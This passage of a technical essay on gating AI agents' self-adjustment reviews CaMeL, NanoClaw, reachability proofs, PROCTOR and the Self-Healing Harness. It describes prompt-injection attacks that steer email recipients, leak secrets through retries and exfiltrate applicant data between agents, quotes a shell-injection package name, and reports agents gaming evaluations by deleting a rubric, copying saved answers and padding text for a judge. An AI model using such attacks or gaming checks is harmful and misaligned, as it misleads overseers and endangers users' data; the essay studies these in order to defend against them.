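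Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

1. fetch the last email;
2. have the quarantined model extract Bob's address from it;
3. send the reminder to that address.

The email can't add a fourth step, because the program exists before anyone opens the email. Writing the program first fixes the control flow, meaning which steps run and in what order.

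The email can still corrupt the data by making the quarantined model return an attacker's address. Willison's original pattern did not prevent this. CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which records the source of each value, including that this address came from an untrusted email. A policy on the send tool then permits known addresses and requires the user's approval for any other.

An agent could adjust its settings under the same scheme. Before reading anything untrusted, the privileged model could write a program that compacts earlier after three overflows. Text read later couldn't rewrite that rule, but untrusted data could still affect whether its condition was met. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), and a hand-written rule is open to the same influence.

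*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL's guarantees have a gap because its interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that doesn't track where information comes from. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and an attacker who can trigger repeated attempts can extract the whole secret. The paper also proves a form of noninterference for its own system, including for agents that write and run code, though the proof doesn't cover leaks through whether a program finishes. In a self-adjusting runtime, code that retries a refused proposal is therefore part of the gate and needs the same scrutiny.

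Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap between agents. In their test, an orchestrating agent collected job applicants' details from a database, summarised them and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. Although CaMeL protected each agent separately, an instruction hidden in the database ended up in the summary. The notification agent received the summary as part of its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. A gate should therefore treat a change requested by another agent as untrusted, even if that agent has its own protections.

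### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Most published results use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, chat and travel, with attacks planted in the data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's originally reported completion rate as 67 percent. The rate depends heavily on the model. In figures reprinted in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), CaMeL completed 74.3 percent of the travel tasks with o4-mini on its high setting, but only 1.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A newer system in the same comparison completed 64.3 percent of the travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that model can do most of them.

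Later tests found larger drops in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL's released code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test set-up and were promoting a rival system, so their figure may understate how many tasks CaMeL can complete.

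Peters-Gill and colleagues compared five models with and without CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that needed several agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This drop may keep shrinking as models get better at planning ahead. But these runs used no security policies, and Garby and colleagues report that enabling CaMeL's policies halves its completion rate on the banking tasks. A full deployment could therefore lower the completion rate considerably more.

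In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. Their extension, which keeps untrusted data out of the instructions that agents send each other, cut it to zero. One of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without either defense, though the researchers warn that attacks tailored to it might succeed.

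Separating only self-adjustment would probably reduce task performance much less than separating whole tasks. CaMeL fails some tasks partly because it has to plan how to handle data it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent could do the work while the runtime isolated only the choice of settings. None of these papers measured that arrangement.

### Letting the model fill in values

A form lets the model choose an amount as well as an action, for example by requesting a turn limit of 55. The designer sets the fields and the range allowed for each, and the model chooses values within those ranges. A form is suitable when the right value varies too finely for a menu, as it might for the time limit on a slow test suite.

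The extra precision makes testing harder. If the turn limit can be any whole number from 10 to 160 instead of one of five values, the number of combinations rises from 960 to 28,992. If the compaction threshold can also be any whole percentage from 60 to 90, it rises to 224,688. The menu is the better choice unless the designer can say why 55 turns would be better than 40 or 80.

Range checks can also fail subtly. Suppose the runtime stores the compaction threshold as a fraction and rejects any value below 0.6 or above 0.9. Python's standard JSON parser accepts a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and every ordering comparison with NaN is false. NaN passes the check because it is neither below 0.6 nor above 0.9. Before each call, the runtime checks whether the context has reached the threshold. That comparison is now always false, so the runtime never compacts again. The check should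 instead accept a value only if it is at least 0.6 and at most 0.9, because NaN fails both comparisons.

The code should refuse any value that is out of range. Some programs would instead reduce a request for 5,000 turns to the maximum of 160. That stays within the bound, but the program would then be making the largest change allowed in response to a sign of confusion or attack.

Text fields need more care than numeric ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to reading today's calendar and emailing it to the user's boss. A prompt injection in the calendar can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email. A text field in a form is open to the same attack.

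### Letting the model draft the change

With a draft, the model writes the change itself, such as a new instruction, a script or a request for software. The designer cannot know in advance what the change will be, so the gate has to check each draft when it arrives, using a policy, tests or a human reviewer. Drafts suit rare changes that are valuable enough to justify a review.

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, sets out five responses for a gate that checks agents' actions: allow, deny, modify, defer, and ask for stronger authorisation. Deferring means suspending an action when the gate lacks the information to decide. For instance, a gate for settings might hold a draft until the current task ends. Errico assumes that an attacker may have compromised both the model and the code that coordinates it, so the check happens where the action takes effect.

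Errico also wants the gate to consider whether an action matches the user's original request. That could catch a draft that satisfies every rule but has nothing to do with the task. But judging intent requires interpretation, and if a language model does this, text in the draft may sway it.

When a person decides, the approval has to cover the exact change. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply to an email, and the approval permits the next message the agent sends, whatever it contains. An injected instruction makes the agent send private data first, which uses up the approval, so the runtime blocks her real reply. If Alice instead approves the exact text, the runtime blocks any message that differs from it. A gate for drafts can do the same by storing a fingerprint of the text the person saw and applying only a draft that matches it. Errico also cites research in which attackers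 forged approval requests or made the displayed action differ from the real one, so the gate should build the request itself. All of these protections depend on the approver reading the request.

### NanoClaw's two operations

NanoClaw combines a two-item menu, a form and a person's approval. It runs each agent in a container, a kind of sandbox. According to its documentation, as of October 2026 NanoClaw's self-modification module offers exactly two operations that change the container. `install_packages` installs software, and `add_mcp_server` connects a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools.

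To install software, the agent submits a list of one to 20 packages from apt or npm, two widely used software catalogues, and may add a reason. The package names must match strict patterns that exclude version numbers, command options and shell special characters. The patterns matter because the host, the machine outside the container, passes the names to a shell. Without them, a "package" called `curl; rm -rf ~` would install curl and then delete the user's files. Code in the container checks the request, and the host checks it again. The host's check matters more because an attacker who had taken over the container could skip the first one.

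To add a tool server, the agent gives a name and either a command to run or a web address. Remote addresses must use encryption and can't contain credentials. The agent can't use this operation to replace a server that belongs to a plugin, and the host checks this before asking for approval and again when applying the change. The operation doesn't provide passwords or keys. The agent is supposed to enter a placeholder, which a separate gateway replaces with the real value when it is needed.

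The host then sends an administrator a card showing the agent's name, its reason and the packages, command or address it requested. The host looks first for an administrator of that agent's group, then for a global administrator, then for an owner. If it can't reach anyone, the request fails. If the administrator approves a package request, the host updates the configuration, rebuilds the agent's container image and restarts it, then prompts the agent to check the result. A new tool server needs only a restart. The module is optional, and without it the host silently drops every request.

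The agent can edit its memory and standing instructions without asking, because both are ordinary files in a folder it can write to. However, two files in that folder are read-only: the container's configuration and the combined instruction file that the runtime generates. The runtime's source code, stored elsewhere in the container, is also read-only. The agent therefore can't grant itself packages by editing the configuration directly.

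The free edits are the weaker part of the design, because an injected sentence can remain in the standing instructions, and NanoClaw keeps no approval record or version history for those files. Such a sentence can lead the agent to request a package and give a convincing reason. The administrator would read that reason on the card and could tell little from the package name about what the package does. Requests also can't specify a version, so approving a package doesn't fix which release the host will install.

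In NanoClaw, the administrator decides which packages become permanent, but an agent can install npm packages in its current workspace without approval if they don't carry over to other sessions. An unapproved package can therefore run and affect whatever the container can reach.

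## Working out how far the permitted actions can reach

A gate checks one change at a time, but an agent may make dozens of changes over a few weeks, each starting from the settings left by the last. A designer who has approved every permitted action may still not know which combinations of settings the agent can reach. A short program can list all of these combinations for the coding agent, but for some other designs no program can list them all.

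### Configurations and the reachable set

A configuration is one value for each setting that the agent can change. The examples below start from

c₀ = (medium model, medium effort, 20 turns, 80 percent, 1 retry).

An action is a function that takes one configuration and returns another. Given c₀, `more_turns` returns the same list with a limit of 40 turns. If the limit is already 160, `more_turns` returns the configuration unchanged.

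The reachable set R contains every configuration that some sequence of actions can produce from c₀. A program can build it in rounds:

R₀ = {c₀}

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ plus every a(c), for each configuration c in Rₙ and each action a

R₁ has 11 members, c₀ and the ten configurations one step away. Once a round adds nothing new, the set is complete, because later rounds would only apply the same actions to the same configurations. Mathematicians call the result the closure of the start under the actions. In code:

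```
reached = {start}
waiting = [start]
while waiting is not empty:
    c = remove_first(waiting)
    for action in ACTIONS:
        d = action(c)
        if d is not in reached:
            add d to reached
            add d to waiting
```

For the coding agent, R contains all 3 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 960 configurations, because the agent can move each setting along its whole list without changing the others. The program finds them with 9,600 function calls, which take a fraction of a second.

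### What the count is good for

The menu allows 11 outcomes at each decision (ten actions or no change), so each decision can carry at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits of information. The configuration holds just under 10 bits, so an attacker can't store a longer message in it for later tasks. By comparison, a 100-character instruction in lower-case letters and spaces could hold 475 bits. But bits don't measure harm, since one bit would be enough to switch off shell approval if that were on the menu.

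Opposite corners of the set, such as all the lowest values and all the highest, are 2 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 15 steps apart. If the runtime makes the agent wait six hours before each change, moving between them takes at least 90 hours. The distance from the actual start matters more. The agent needs only eight steps, or 48 hours, to get from c₀ to the large model, maximum effort, 160 turns and three retries. Someone who reads the log once a week could easily miss this move.

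The number of configurations also determines the cost of testing them all. Running each of the 960 configurations on 20 short tasks, at an average of $0.10 a run, costs $1,920. A company could afford that for each major release, and would then have tested every configuration the agent could run in.

### Proving a rule for every reachable configuration

An invariant is a statement that is true of every reachable configuration, such as "the turn limit is at most 160". With 960 configurations, a program can simply check each one. For larger sets the designer needs a proof, and it has two parts:

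1. The statement is true at the start.
2. If it is true of a configuration, it is still true after any action.

Abel, Chapman and Demaine (2024) call this the invariant principle in their lecture notes *State machines* and prove it by induction on the number of actions. After zero actions the configuration is c₀, where the statement is true by part 1. Suppose the statement is true of every configuration the agent can reach in n actions. Any configuration the agent can reach in n + 1 actions is a(c), for some permitted action a and some configuration c it can reach in n. The statement is true of c, so by part 2 it is true of a(c). It therefore holds after any number of actions.

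The principle works even when the set is infinite and no program could check every state in it. MIT's *State Machines* (2015), a textbook section that credits the principle to the computer scientist Robert Floyd, gives the example of a robot that starts at (0, 0) on an endless grid and moves one square diagonally at each step. Each move changes the sum of its coordinates by −2, 0 or 2, so the sum stays even and the robot can never reach (1, 0), where the sum is odd.

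A statement can be true of every reachable configuration and still fail part 2 of the proof. Suppose a developer writes `more_turns` as "double the limit if it is below 160", and `fewer_turns` halves the limit and stops at 10. Starting from 20, the agent can only reach limits of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160, so "the limit is at most 160" is true of every reachable configuration. Part 2 fails for this statement because a limit of 100 would satisfy it and then double to 200. Every action preserves the stronger statement "the limit is 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160", which implies the weaker one.

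The proof covers only changes made through the permitted actions. An operator might set the limit to 100 by hand, and the agent could then raise it to 200. Code should therefore check the invariant again whenever it loads a configuration that somebody else may have edited.

Most useful invariants are simple to check. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) groups invariants for agent frameworks into five classes: data leaks, budgets, forbidden tools and destinations, consistency with the agent's memory and task, and complete logs. A program can check whether a given action satisfies each one.

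### Acceptable steps that add up badly

At c₀, the agent can make at most 40 model calls on a task, because each of its 20 turns allows one call and one retry. If a call with a long context costs $0.05 and the provider charges for failed attempts, the task costs at most $2. Suppose the agent then raises its turn limit in three steps and its retry limit in two. The maximum number of calls goes from 40 to 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640. Each step at most doubles the maximum cost, and a reviewer might approve any of them, but together they raise it to $32.

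The designer can prevent this with a joint limit, which restricts two settings together:

turns × (1 + retries) ≤ 160

| Turn limit | 0 retries | 1 retry | 2 retries | 3 retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
| 80 | 80 | 160 | 240 | 320 |
| 160 | 160 | 320 | 480 | 640 |

Five of the 20 pairs break the limit. The other 15 leave 15 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 720 configurations, and the most expensive task now costs $8. The agent can still use 160 turns, but if it is at 80 turns with one retry, it has to give up the retry before moving to 160. The spending cap is still necessary because the joint limit restricts only the number of calls, not the model's size or effort.

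To enforce the limit, the gate has to check the whole configuration an action would produce, not just the action's name or the new value of one setting. It also has to handle proposals one at a time. At 80 turns with no retries, either `more_turns` or `more_retries` would allow 160 calls. If the gate checks both proposals against the old configuration, both pass, and together they allow 320 calls.

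*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives a financial example of the same fault, known as write skew. Two agents share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and since neither sees the other's decision, they overspend by $5,000. Sterling's remedy is a single decision-maker that sees the whole state and commits a change only if every invariant still holds. Part 2 of the proof is then true by construction, even if a model hallucinates or an attacker writes the proposals. Sterling acknowledges that the system will also enforce a badly specified invariant.

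The checking program may have bugs too. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) checked the main rules of an agent runtime by listing every reachable state of several small models, including ones with 291, 273 and 72 states. Each rule also had a deliberately broken model in which the checker had to find a violation. In one, an action could bypass the gate, and the checker found the shortest route to that violation, which took four steps. The coding agent's designer could similarly delete the joint limit, run the search from c₀ and confirm that it finds a violation after three steps.

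Soni graded this work alone. The models leave out the learned parts of the system, so the results cover only the gate's logic. Even for that logic, the models may differ from the code that runs. Soni replays recorded runs through the models to catch such differences, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

Soni's runtime also shrinks the reachable set by letting the agent tighten its own policy but allowing only a person to loosen it. If the coding agent could only lower its turn limit and retries, it could reach just four of the 20 pairs from c₀. But an agent that has cut itself to 10 turns, perhaps because of one bad week or an attacker, stays there until a person raises the limit.

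### Settings that make counting useless

Suppose the designer also lets the agent switch 12 tools on or off. That multiplies the 960 configurations by 2¹² = 4,096, giving 3,932,160. A program can still check all of them against a simple rule such as the joint limit, but testing them all at the same price would cost nearly $7.9 million.

Testing each tool separately is cheaper but misses what tools can do together. A tool that reads private files and a tool that posts to a website may each be acceptable alone but not together. Twelve tools make 66 pairs, which a person could review in a day or two, but also 220 groups of three. Offering a few prepared sets of tools is usually better. Four sets would give 3,840 configurations, which would cost $7,680 to test.

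A free-text prompt makes enumeration hopeless, because the number of possible prompts multiplies the count as well.

### Authority and behaviour

Allowing free text in an action can break bounds on the agent's behaviour, but it leaves bounds on its authority intact. A bound on authority limits what the agent can affect, as in "the agent can send email only to these three addresses". A bound on behaviour limits what it will do with that authority, as in "the agent never sends a misleading email".

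Code can enforce the bound on email addresses by checking each recipient against the list, so the bound holds however the prompt changes. The proof of the invariant is short because no permitted action changes the list. But whether an email is misleading depends on what the model writes, and a new prompt can change that completely.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime in which agents may change their prompts, skills and generated tools, while a separate layer decides which files and services an operation can reach. The paper doesn't claim to prove that an agent will reason safely.

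Limiting the agent to a menu of configurations lets the designer test how each one behaves before the agent uses it. These tests don't prove that a configuration will always behave well, because one that does well on a small sample of twenty tasks may do badly on the next.

Predicting whether an agent will stay within its authority is also much harder than keeping it there. *SoK* (2025), a survey of authorization for agents, proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will always respect a fixed set of permissions. A runtime can instead check each request as it arrives and refuse those outside the permissions.

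This works only if the permissions describe what a tool can reach. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an allowlist that includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The agent can pass a forbidden program to the interpreter as data while requesting only tools on the list. A test runner creates the same problem for a coding agent that writes its own tests. Franco and Gershenson also prove that no filter can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one while allowing all the rest. Their proof concerns recognising dangerous programs, which a designer can avoid relying on by running everything in a sandbox with no credentials or network connection.

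Gates that judge drafts face a related limit, since a gate that never admits an unsafe program must refuse some safe ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) considers a gatekeeper that admits a program only with a proof of safety that it can check. Its example is a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless exactly if the conjecture is true, which nobody knows. Refusing some safe changes may be tolerable for self-adjustment, since the agent can usually manage without a change that nobody can verify.

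### When actions can hand out permissions

None of the actions so far has given anyone new permissions. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied systems in which actions do. They represented permissions as a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed list of commands changes the table. One command might check that Sam owns a file and, if so, give Joe the right to read it. Others create files or subjects.

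The table corresponds to the configuration, and the commands correspond to the actions. The designer wants to know whether any sequence of commands can leak a right, meaning enter it in a cell that didn't have it before. For the answer to be useful, the designer first removes trusted subjects who could grant the right but won't.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system and every starting table. They showed how to build a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that works on an endless tape, out of permissions:

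1. Each subject represents one cell of the tape and owns the subject that represents the next cell.
2. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol in its cell. One further right marks the machine's position and its current state.
3. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes some rights and enters others.
4. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject.

A particular right then leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every machine, so none can always determine whether the right leaks. For at least one fixed set of commands, no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting table.

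The proof needs commands that both create a subject and give it rights. If each command can do only one of these things, the question becomes decidable. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li identify two errors in the 1976 paper, including one in its analysis of this restricted case, and give a corrected proof for that case. The question is also decidable if no command can create anything, but answering it probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the table. Franco and Gershenson find the same level of difficulty for agents with limited context and running time.

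Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* state that the question remains undecidable in the monotonic case, where commands can add rights but not remove them. Other restrictions make it decidable. *Foundational Results*, an O'Reilly textbook chapter, describes a system from the same year, by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, in which the question can be answered in time proportional to the system's size.

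A fixed allowlist isn't enough to keep an agent runtime's set of reachable configurations small if one of the allowed actions is too powerful. Suppose the list includes "start a helper agent and give it any of my permissions", and helpers can use this action too. The number of helpers is then unlimited, and so is the set of reachable configurations. A cap of five helpers, each with any subset of 12 permissions, makes the set finite but still allows up to 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) combinations.

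The designer can still prove useful things about this runtime, such as that no helper has a permission the original agent lacked at the start. This is true before any helpers exist. Starting a helper only copies permissions that its creator already has, so the statement remains true, provided no other action grants permissions. By induction, it holds for any number of helpers. Harrison and colleagues' theorem rules out a general method that works for all systems, but they stressed that it still allows proofs about particular ones. The designer therefore has to choose actions simple enough for a proof.

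### A list that can edit itself

In the 1976 model, commands can change the permissions but not the list of commands. An agent that can edit its own allowlist can change that list too, and the consequences depend on where the new entries come from.

If the agent can add only actions that a developer has already written, the list of permitted actions becomes part of the configuration. The agent can add an action and then use it, so the designer should work out the reachable set as if all of those actions were already on the list.

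If the agent can write new actions as code, those actions can do anything that the process running them can do. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves an extreme case, in which a program that can modify every part of itself can become any other program through some sequence of changes. The paper adds that an evaluator, which decides which changes to keep, affects the route but doesn't limit which programs are reachable in principle. However, the proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change. A gate that always blocks certain changes does shrink the reachable set as defined here, as long as the program can't rewrite the gate.

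## Testing a proposed change before it is kept

A permitted change can still make the agent worse. The gate can confirm that `compact_earlier` is on the menu and that the result respects every joint limit, but only a test can show whether the agent then finishes more of its work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) includes a full record of one run in which diagnosing an agent's failures, drafting a better prompt and grading the draft took about 15,000 tokens, while re-running the 100 test cases took about 45 million. It makes sense to start with the checks that use few tokens, and to run real tasks only for changes that pass them.

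### Fixed checks in PROCTOR

Wahi's system, PROCTOR, improves the prompts of agents that review contracts and code. The changes are free-text drafts. PROCTOR divides the work among four roles:

- The Critic reads the failed cases and diagnoses the cause, but can't suggest new wording.
- The Optimizer turns the diagnosis into a patch (a small set of edits to the prompt), but can't run or apply it.
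- The Teacher grades the patch against a written rubric, but can't edit it.
- The Orchestrator runs the evaluations, applies approved patches and keeps all the records.

The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher are language models without tools, and they see only what the Orchestrator sends them. Before the Teacher sees a patch, the Orchestrator runs four mechanical checks:

1. The patch adds at most one worked example.
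2. It makes at most two edits to the instructions, or five if the Critic has called for a restructuring.
3. The new text doesn't tell the agent to read files, search, run commands or call outside services.
4. The patched prompt still parses, and the output format it declares hasn't changed.

Let S be the current prompt, p the patch and S ⊕ p the patched prompt. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes all four checks and 0 otherwise. T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves, and R is the share of training cases that the agent passes. The Orchestrator applies the patch only if

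M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

and keeps it only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

A failed mechanical check therefore overrides the Teacher's approval, however persuasive the argument for the patch. The Teacher can also reject a patch that passed the checks. Wahi describes the Orchestrator as an agent too, so an auditor should confirm that it can't skip the checks.

The check for tool instructions is the weakest of the four because it is a denylist of known phrasings. A patch containing the same instruction in different words gets through.

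The last condition accepts ties, so a patch stays if it makes no measurable difference. On a suite of 17 cases, it also stays if it makes the agent slightly worse without causing any passing case to fail. Over many rounds, the prompt could fill up with edits that nobody has shown to help. Requiring a strict improvement would stop this, but it would also reject useful edits whose effect is too small for 17 cases to reveal.

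### How deleting a rubric improved the score

An early prototype shows why the re-evaluation itself needs protection. The prototype was tuning a model that rated codebases from 1 to 5, and the model's ratings differed from the reference ratings by 0.96 points on average. The optimizer then proposed replacing the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the model returned prose that lacked the expected fields, and the program that read its answers filled in a 3 wherever it found no rating.

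A constant rating of 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the model's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell to 0.92. The prototype promoted the gutted prompt as the best candidate, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

PROCTOR's final condition would also have kept this patch, because the measurement did improve. The fault was in the program that read the answers. If that program had failed closed, counting unreadable answers as wrong, the prompt without its rubric would have scored worst. PROCTOR's fourth check might also reject such a patch, if deleting the rubric also deleted the declared output format.

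Wahi reports other cases in which the score improved but the agent got worse or did not change. In one, a data-loading bug marked some contracts as compliant even though they lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the evaluation counted this as an error, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. In another suite, agents with access to files found the saved answers and copied them. They passed all 47 cases, while the same agent without file access passed 68.1 percent.

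The copying was discovered because one of the 47 cases was faulty. Its reference answer treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no honest reading of the contract would produce. Wahi now plants such cases, which he calls canaries, and investigates any perfect score on a suite that contains one. The method works against unanticipated ways of cheating, unless the agent cheats selectively and fails the canary.

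The judging model was hard to improve. After four successive rewrites of its rubric, its ratings exactly matched the reference for 23 of 54 codebases, down from 25 at the start. Making it write its reasons before its score raised this to 28. Wahi concludes that constraints on a model's output work better than advice. That may be right, but the evidence is a difference of five codebases in a single run, and another model had produced 39 of the 54 reference ratings.

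### The thirteen refusals

Over about 50 iterations on ten suites, Wahi counts 13 occasions on which PROCTOR's fixed rules refused or reversed a change:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to use tools | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The agent passed a canary | 1 |

The count is somewhat inflated. It includes the gutted rubric, which the prototype's gate had promoted. Both refusals for too many examples also came from a mismatch between two files. The Optimizer followed its instructions, which allowed three examples, but the check allowed only one.

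The six falls in the pass rate are the most informative results, because the Teacher had approved each of those patches. In the worst case, the Teacher read the patch and found nothing wrong, and only running the agent revealed that the patch cut the pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 percent.

These figures come from one company's work with one family of models. The suites have between 9 and 100 cases, and each pass rate is from a single run. Wahi says that repeating a run usually changed the result by at most one case, but one case in a suite of nine is 11 percentage points. PROCTOR normally holds back some cases to check that an improvement carries over to tasks the Optimizer hasn't seen, but it skips this for suites with fewer than 20 cases. Only the 100-case suite provides much evidence of improvement. Its pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-back ones.

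### Replaying tasks the agent has already done

PROCTOR tunes prompts on prepared suites. An agent that adjusts itself during real work needs test cases from that work, and these should include protected cases, which are past tasks that the agent handled well. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a runtime that collects its own cases and uses them to test rules the agent writes for itself. It works as follows:

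1. After each turn, an evaluation service scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1. It raises a flag if the score has gone ten turns without a gain of at least 0.02 and has never reached 0.5, or if it falls more than 0.15 below its best value.
2. A flag leads to a closer look at the latest turn, including whether the agent chose the right tool and gave it the right arguments. If one of these scores is below its threshold too, the runtime saves the session as a case for replay. The agent gets a notice.
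3. The agent reads the notice, inspects the record and drafts a rule, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action."
4. The runtime replays at most three failure cases of the same kind and at most two protected cases, with the draft rule in the agent's context.
5. The gate keeps the rule if the score it was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 on at least one failure case, and no score falls by 0.05 or more on any replayed case.

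Suppose a rule raises the score on a failure case from 0.30 to 0.60 but lowers the tool score on a protected case from 0.90 to 0.80. The gate rejects the rule, because any drop beyond the margin disqualifies it, however large the improvement.

The runtime saves a session only when something in it went wrong, so its protected cases are the parts of flawed sessions that went well, such as correct tool calls in a task that the agent never finished. Sessions that went well throughout aren't protected, though a designer could easily save some of those too.

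The runtime also applies a draft rule while testing it, so the rule can affect the agent's current work before the gate has decided on it. Bounded self-adjustment does not allow this. Replaying saved sessions in a sandbox would give the same evidence without exposing live tasks to an untested rule.

### Rules that fixed one thing and broke another

Tayebati and colleagues ran this system with four models on AppWorld (tasks in everyday apps), Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench (customer service). Across the 16 runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244.

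Replay decided 803 of these cases, and the gate refused 383 rules. Of those, 172 hadn't fixed the failure that prompted them, and 211 had fixed it but made a protected case worse. A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211, which were a third of the 631 rules that fixed their failure in replay. Each test included at most two protected cases, so the tests probably missed further damage.

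Some of the 211 may be noise, however. The gate compares each replay with the score that the runtime recorded when it saved the session. Failure cases were selected for low scores and protected cases for high ones, so on a second attempt the failures would often score higher and the protected cases lower, even without a new rule. A rule that does nothing will therefore tend to look as if it has fixed the failure and broken the protected case.

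As an extreme example, suppose every task scores either 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. The runtime saves three failures at 0.3 and two protected cases at 0.7, then replays them with a rule that has no effect. At least one failure case improves with probability 1 − 0.5³, and at least one protected case gets worse with probability 1 − 0.5². Both happen in the same replay about 66 percent of the time. Real tasks are less random than this, but Tayebati and colleagues didn't measure how often repeated replays agree, so nobody can say how many of the 211 rules did real damage.

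The remedy is to replay every case with and without the new rule, ideally several times, and compare the results. This at least doubles the number of replays in a test.

### Whether the agents did better

The average task score was higher with the Self-Healing Harness than without it in all 16 pairs of runs, but most of the differences were small. In the largest comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra on 166 AppWorld tasks, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Only two of the 16 confidence intervals exclude zero, and at the usual 95 percent level, 16 comparisons would produce nearly one such result on average if the system had no effect. The consistent direction is some evidence of an effect, but it is weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be, because the pairs share tasks and models and all use the same random seed.

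The runs also don't show that the gate was responsible, because the agents with the Self-Healing Harness received notices about their mistakes and, in most runs, took more turns. Isolating the gate's effect would require comparing this system with an otherwise identical one that admits every draft rule immediately. Tayebati and colleagues describe that experiment but didn't run it.

Total spending rose by a factor of 1.72, from $177 to $304, and trials took much longer because the agent had to wait for its scores after every turn. On AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Terra, the average trial time rose from 17 to 109 seconds. That delay might be too long for a waiting customer, but it could be acceptable for an agent that works overnight.

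The design also assumes the agent isn't trying to get around it. The agent can't edit the gate, the evaluator or the saved cases, but it writes text the evaluator reads, and the evaluator is partly a language model. A rule such as "end each turn by listing everything completed" might raise the progress score without any extra progress. Wahi saw something close to this in PROCTOR, where the optimizer learned to fill an agent's explanations with terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent got no better at finding defects.

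### When accepted rules pile up

Testing rules one at a time doesn't show how they work together. In the AppWorld run with GPT-5.6 Luna, Tayebati and colleagues compared each task with the same task in the run without the Self-Healing Harness, and divided the tasks into quarters by the order in which the agent did them. The average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter to 70 in the last, while the system's advantage shrank:

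| Quarter | Average difference in task score |
|---|---|
| First | +0.017 |
| Second | +0.009 |
| Third | +0.006 |
| Fourth | −0.016 |

By the end, the agent was doing slightly worse than if it had never written a rule. The rules may have given conflicting advice, or the model may have had too much text to attend to, but we can't tell which from the data. The agent was reading 2.52 times as much input per turn as its counterpart, up from 1.50 times in the first quarter.

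The decline might also be luck. A trend this strong would appear by chance in about 2 percent of single runs, but the researchers examined five runs, which raises the chance of seeing at least one such trend to about 10 percent. With GPT-5.6 Terra on the same tasks, the rules grew from 10 to 47 and the advantage didn't shrink steadily.

To guard against this kind of problem, the system replays the saved cases with all the active rules together and fails the set if any score drops by 0.05 or more. This check couldn't have caught the decline, for three reasons. It replays only sessions in which something went wrong, while the decline was an average over all tasks. If 42 tasks each lose 0.016, the average falls by 0.016 but no task comes near the 0.05 margin. And if the agent struggled because it had to search through too many rules, replaying a stored session might not reproduce that search.

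A better guard would track the average score over all recent tasks and compare it with the average from occasional runs without any rules. A limit on the number of active rules would also help, since the agent would have to drop an old rule to add a new one. The system had no such limit in these runs.

The coding agent's five settings can't pile up in this way, because each change replaces an old value.

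### Why three sessions are too few

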